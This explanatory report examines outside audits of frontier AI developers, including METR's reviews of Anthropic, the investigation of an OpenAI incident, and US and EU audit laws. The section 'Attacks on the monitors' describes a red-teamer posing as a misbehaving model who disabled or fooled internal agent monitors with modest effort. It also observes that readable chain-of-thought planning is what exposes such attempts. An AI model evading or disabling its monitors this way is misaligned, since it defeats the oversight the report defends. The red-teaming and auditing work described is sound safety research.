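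The incident doesn't overturn METR's conclusion, because it happened in testing and METR was assessing the risk of something far worse. But it shows that the absence of known incidents proves little. In its 2025 review, METR had already advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing.

METR's May review of the section on automated research was harsher. Besides its objections to the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. From Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic then revised the section, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revision, still found the conclusion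 inadequately supported.

Anthropic had the right to veto the March review and also the October review of its section on misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review and that they changed none of their conclusions. A veto causes the same difficulty as a silent exit.

In its reviews from October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's overall judgement that the risk was low. Anthropic may have been right each time. The May review is the best evidence that METR wasn't just being agreeable, because METR rejected much of Anthropic's argument while accepting its conclusion.

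### Attacks on the monitors

In early 2026, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR (2026) reports that he found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR published its account in March. None severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report.

Playing the part of a misbehaving model, Rein disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But METR added that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes and brainstorming. A model does much of its planning in its chain of thought, which the monitors can read, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what he did. This is reassuring only while models have to plan in readable text.

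The summer test at OpenAI also revealed new vulnerabilities. As of October, the only evidence for the fixes to OpenAI's production safeguards was the company's own statement.

At both companies, one or two outsiders found within three weeks weaknesses that the developer hadn't known about. Other weaknesses probably remain. Bringing the testers back for a few days to repeat their successful attacks would help, since a fix that blocks one version of an attack may not block a slight variation.

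### Documented and claimed effects

None of these engagements is publicly known to have delayed a release, and most could hardly have done so. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report after people were already using the model, the *Frontier Risk Report* wasn't tied to any release, and the Hugging Face investigation followed an attack. A developer might also postpone a launch after reading a private draft without disclosing the reason.

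The table lists the clearest changes that followed an audit, and the evidence that they happened.

| Change | What came before it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure on the chain of thought | METR asked for details | METR's description of the exchange and of the revised report |
| Anthropic fixed some weaknesses in its monitoring | METR attacked the monitors | METR's account |
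| OpenAI gave investigators a much fuller set of transcripts | They measured how much was missing | The investigators' own check of the new set |
| OpenAI fixed weaknesses in its production safeguards | METR and Redwood attacked the monitors | OpenAI's statement |
| OpenAI used outside findings in its own analysis of the Hugging Face attack | METR and Redwood investigated | OpenAI's statement |

Only two of these changes affected a safeguard, and for one of them the only public source is the developer. The others improved documents or evidence, which is useful, but a better risk report makes a model safer only if someone acts on it.

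Audits can also easily get too much credit for what developers do afterward. In its March review, METR advised Anthropic to have people attack its monitoring, and about two weeks later published the results of Rein's attack. But METR says an Anthropic employee had started that collaboration, and outsiders can't tell whether the review played any part. METR also urged Anthropic to monitor a much larger share of its sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool. If Anthropic later did so, it might have been planning to anyway.

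Auditors' disagreements with developers are easier to document than the effects of audits, because auditors publish the disagreements themselves. The strongest example comes from METR's November work on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic said it didn't believe they had reached.

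The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that the company would publish its own analysis of its progress and where it stands relative to its safety policy. In the post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he also promised new safety and security measures. These could become the first major change to a developer's safeguards after a public disagreement with an auditor, although Anthropic would still have to show that they weren't already planned.

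### A few auditors and thousands of staff

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic let METR's team in in October. He expects the six to use most of their capacity keeping up with the company's documents. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and nobody learns about problems in the other areas. He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds embedded auditors as its models become more capable.

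In the Hugging Face investigation, three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read in full. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if the average was only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

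AI agents made the job possible by searching the full set of transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, but they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the 12 searches, including one for attempts to evade security checks, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis of the full set. The investigators had to rely substantially on the agents, despite having caught them missing data and inventing differences between datasets.

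Greenblatt said afterwards that researchers lacked good approaches for overseeing large groups of AI agents, according to Mother Jones. Semafor treated the investigation as a real-world test of the idea that people will have plenty of their own AI to counter rogue AI, and concluded that the idea "came up short". That conclusion seems too strong for six rushed days with one model. The investigators reconstructed most of what happened, and they say they couldn't have done it in the time available without AI.

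The computing was expensive as well. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. At $500,000 per person-year, the 18 person-days on site would have cost about $40,000, a tenth as much. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work by limiting how much text its models would process for them each minute. It raised that limit tenfold over the three visits. An auditor without the free use and the higher limit would have read far less.

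Good sampling can partly make up for the shortage of people. By tracing 100 random messages, the investigators could estimate how complete a huge dataset was without reading most of it. With one failure in 100, the usual 95 percent bound on the untraceable share is just under 5 percent. This answers part of Krell's objection, but sampling works best for questions with a clear yes-or-no answer. It is much less useful for finding a rare, well-hidden act of sabotage or for understanding why hundreds of agents decided to cooperate.

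Hiring more auditors will take time. The six people at Anthropic are more than a tenth of METR's full-time staff, and similar teams at all six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 36 people, most of the organisation. Developers could provide extra help with the reading sooner by lending their own engineers, but those engineers would be helping to audit their employer. For now, auditors will have to leave much of the material unread, and they should disclose which parts, as Wijk and colleagues did.

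## Audits required by law

Frontier developers have so far given auditors access voluntarily. The first American law requiring them to hire an auditor won't apply until 2028, and the most ambitious bill is still in Congress. The table lists the main measures.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Developers covered | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Every year from 2028 |
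| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Any that choose to take part | Voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Large frontier developers | None |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Before a House committee, with a rewrite under way | Two tiers, set by revenue and AI spending | Every year for both tiers, with a second assessment for the upper tier |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, but the Code is voluntary | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | External evaluation for signatories, with exceptions |

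Under all but one of the measures that provide for outside auditors, the developer chooses the auditor and normally pays it. The exception is the European Commission's power to appoint its own experts.

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate frontier developers and the first to make them hire an independent auditor. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

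The requirement covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Cooley, the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assesses its internal controls, identifies material deviations and recommends improvements. Auditors must have suitable expertise, be free of specified conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards.

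The Act makes each developer publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how the developer defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. An Illinois auditor will therefore check whether a developer does what it promised. None of OpenAI's pilots checks this. But each developer sets its own thresholds, so one that sets them too high could still pass the audit by following its framework.

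Cooley describes the auditor's duties but no specific right to see records or question staff. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have explicitly given auditors everything the developer produced to comply with the law and any other materials reasonably necessary for the assessment, according to *AI Audits*, a 2025 legal memo. An auditor can't say much about internal controls without that kind of access.

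Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A bad report doesn't stop a release, but the attorney general can use it to decide what to investigate. Cooley warns companies that these reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Cooley also advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which could limit an Illinois auditor's access to records, as it already limits METR's access at Anthropic.

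### New York and California

New York and California both considered audit mandates and dropped them. *AI Audits* reports that an early version of New York's RAISE Act required an annual audit, a review of internal controls and a certification signed by the lead auditor. California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but an amendment in September 2025 removed the requirement. As enacted, both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state attorney general can enforce them. Neither law gives outsiders a right to check whether a company follows its framework, so a false account of its practices may go unnoticed until there is an incident or an employee speaks up.

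California returned to the subject on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations, the kind of body that the nonprofit Fathom promotes. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating these organisations, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

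SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire a verifier. A developer that hires one may pay market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The statute doesn't guarantee the verifier access or require anyone to publish an assessment of a developer. Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the legislature, but the report covers the verifier's own methods, governance and funding, not the developers it audits. The penalties apply to verifiers, and the agency must have procedures for suspending or ending their designation over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity.

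An earlier version offered developers much more in return. Under the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but doesn't decide it. This gives developers less reason to take part, but also makes a lenient audit less useful to them, because a court can examine how good the audit was.

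### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill contains two separate checks, and the largest developers would need both.

| | Compliance audit | Ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
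| Who does it | A competent third party | A verification organisation with a federal licence |
| Main question | Did the developer substantially follow its own framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| How often | Every year | A report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time |

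The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois, with the auditor's access spelled out. The developer must give the auditor timely access to all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The report must name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest.

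Under this part of the bill, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so it couldn't hire Goodfire for this audit, but OpenAI could. The bill doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Accenture's business of deploying Claude would count. The licensing rules for the second check are stricter, because an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole.

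### How much risk is acceptable

The licensed verifier must judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The bill gives no formula, but an example using expected values shows the difficulty. Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $100 billion. If the chance of the disaster is 5 percent, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes. At 15 percent, the expected loss is $15 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a chance well enough to tell 5 percent from 15, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the same model.

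Fathom thinks competition can deal with this. It praises the bill for not writing one testing method into law and for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice (Fathom, 2026). A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a fix that would have worked. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, and perhaps to recommend more fixes than a model needs.

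The bill would make verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier that was only careless could lose its licence but would not have to pay the victims damages.

### After a bad report

The bill sets a timetable for the licensed verifier's reports:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time.
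2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends that opinion and its own summary of the findings to the Under Secretary. By the same deadline, it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

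The first step would let the government see the verifier's original finding, whereas in voluntary audits only the developer sees the first draft. The verifier and developer could still talk informally beforehand.

The Under Secretary could also read the unredacted report and rule on whether a redaction is too broad, which nobody outside Anthropic could do when METR published its study in November. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check whether the findings can be reproduced, much like the repeat measurements that helped keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

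If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

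The bill is much weaker when no catastrophe is imminent. It penalises developers that don't hire a verifier, refuse access or fail to respond to a report, but it doesn't directly penalise them for leaving a problem unfixed. A developer could arguably comply by replying that it would do nothing about the verifier's recommendations. Regulations could close this gap, because the bill requires the Under Secretary to set out when corrective action is mandatory. Even Fathom wants the government to have more tools for making companies fix weaknesses early.

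The ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million over a year. That is more than a fifth of revenue for a developer earning about $1.7 billion a year, just above the upper revenue threshold, but only about 0.7 percent for one earning $50 billion. Some companies might prefer paying the penalty to opening their records.

### The bill's prospects

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, the bill is being rewritten. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the subject of METR's November study.

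The July version would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. The summary from Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that version targets, so a federal law could have displaced the Illinois audit before anyone had carried one out. Stricter state laws would survive under the rewrite that Trahan outlined on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November.

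A bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January has to be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then control both houses, but at a debate in Washington on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### The EU's Code of Practice

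The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but the Act doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor for this.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, provides for external evaluators. Following the Code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. *AI Audits* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

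Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The Code allows two exceptions:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
- The company looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

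The second exception could matter a good deal when the field has only a few dozen organisations. A developer could also abuse it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept and then saying that it had found nobody. The Code makes this somewhat harder by requiring the developer to explain the lack of an external evaluation in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

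Under the Code, evaluators should get adequate time, information and resources and be able to work without interference. Signatories also commit that, after release, they will give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards, and will not sue them for good-faith testing. This is better access than many outside testers have had, but it covers only the model, so an evaluator would still learn little about how the company behaves.

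Under the Code, the results go to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most.

### Experts appointed by the Commission

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, either when the provider's documents aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do the evaluation. It can also demand access to the model through its API or by other technical means, including source code.

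These experts wouldn't depend on the developer for this job or future ones, which is the strongest guarantee of independence in any of the laws. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act provides for an inspection when something looks wrong, so a developer could go for years without one. It does not require the Commission to publish what its independent experts find, and it leaves the procedure for choosing and involving them to separate implementing rules. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for practice to develop.

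### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the audit. The employer or the tool's vendor hires the auditor.

The main measure is an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

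If a tool selects 30 percent of the women who apply and 40 percent of the men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a very low ratio, keep using the tool and still comply, though it might then face a discrimination claim under another law.

Few employers published the required documents. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools.

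The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence a human decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided that it didn't apply or uses no such tool. Auditors have also told researchers that some clients paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

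The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

The frontier AI laws should avoid the worst of this because they use computing power and revenue to determine who is covered, so a company has less room to decide that it isn't. The FRONTIER Act would also have the government publish a list of registered large developers, so a missing audit would be easy to notice.

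### Yearly audits of large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission publicly names the online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

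The platforms mostly hired established firms. In the first round, EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and the consultancy FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, a much smaller specialist in AI assurance, audited Wikipedia. A legal mandate alone therefore doesn't bring in many new auditors, and large accounting firms have an advantage over research nonprofits in a market like this.

These audits aim at reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels accountants use, and the auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. When the first reports came out in late 2024, several of the largest platforms received negative overall opinions, so being paid by the platforms didn't stop auditors from criticising them. But under the rules, a negative conclusion on a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails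 one duty out of dozens gets the same opinion as one that fails most of them. Readers have to go through a very long report to tell the two apart.

The auditors also struggled with the law's vaguer duties, such as assessing "systemic risks", because there was little agreement about what makes a good assessment. Some relied on the platform's own definitions, and some declined to reach a conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating.

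After a negative opinion, the platform has a month to say how it will carry out the recommendations or to justify not doing so. The Commission can impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, but it doesn't have to act on an audit. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation opened two years earlier, before any of the audits existed.

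### Why require audits

The best argument for a mandate is that voluntary audits can put the developers that allow them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's openness to METR led to a public correction of its risk report, and a rival that refused access would have avoided this. If every large developer had to accept an audit, openness would be less of a disadvantage, and none could quietly withdraw after an unfavourable private report.

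A mandate also gives auditors more leverage over access. They could cite the law instead of negotiating with the company, and a developer that refused them records would risk a fine. *AI Audits* adds that regulators, customers, insurers and company boards are more likely to believe an independent finding than a company's account of itself, and can ask for fixes before an accident.

This has support from an unusual mix of groups. At the September conference Saxena covered, Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates favour third-party auditing. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute that promotes frontier audits, praising the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" while asking for improvements. A mandate would give groups like AVERI and Fathom more influence, which is a reason to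 check their arguments but not to dismiss them.

### The case for waiting

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said at the December debate that lawmakers first need to decide what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

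Illinois will require auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the profession has no accepted standard for how safe a frontier model should be. The evaluators' own AEF-1 standard covers their working conditions but does not define an acceptable level of model safety. Without such a standard, auditors may use the company's own benchmarks, as some did with the platforms, or measure whatever is easiest to count, as in New York City. A frontier audit of that kind could confirm that every required document exists and is signed, yet miss a dangerous model.

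Waiting for good standards also has a drawback, because auditors learn what to measure largely by doing audits. Some questions, such as whether a company followed the procedures it promised, need very little new science to answer.

The cost of the auditors looks like a weak objection to requiring audits. A six-person team would cost about $3 million a year, based on the rough estimate for METR's team at Anthropic. That is 0.6 percent of revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold. A developer at the lower federal threshold might earn only about $17 million a year, but it would spend more than $330 million a year on AI, so the audit would add less than 1 percent to its AI spending. The developer's own preparation would cost more, and different rules in different states would multiply that cost. Schruers's group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government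 about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and covers all kinds of state AI laws.

The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models for up to 60 days before release, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying them. The agency has staff with security clearances and doesn't depend on the developers' goodwill. But a review before release would reveal little about models that a company keeps for its own use, so it would work better as a complement to an audit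 of the company than as a replacement.

Conflicts of interest worry even people who are open to a mandate. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator at the December debate, said that his state is considering mandatory audits but must decide how to handle companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Lawmakers there also want to avoid expanding government, but the most reliable remedy is for a public body to assign the auditors, and the state would have to create or enlarge one to do that.

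The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for the shortage of verifiers. Developers in the upper tier wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed the first one with room for a client. However, that single licence would set the deadline for all of them, so several of the world's largest companies could have to compete for one small verifier.
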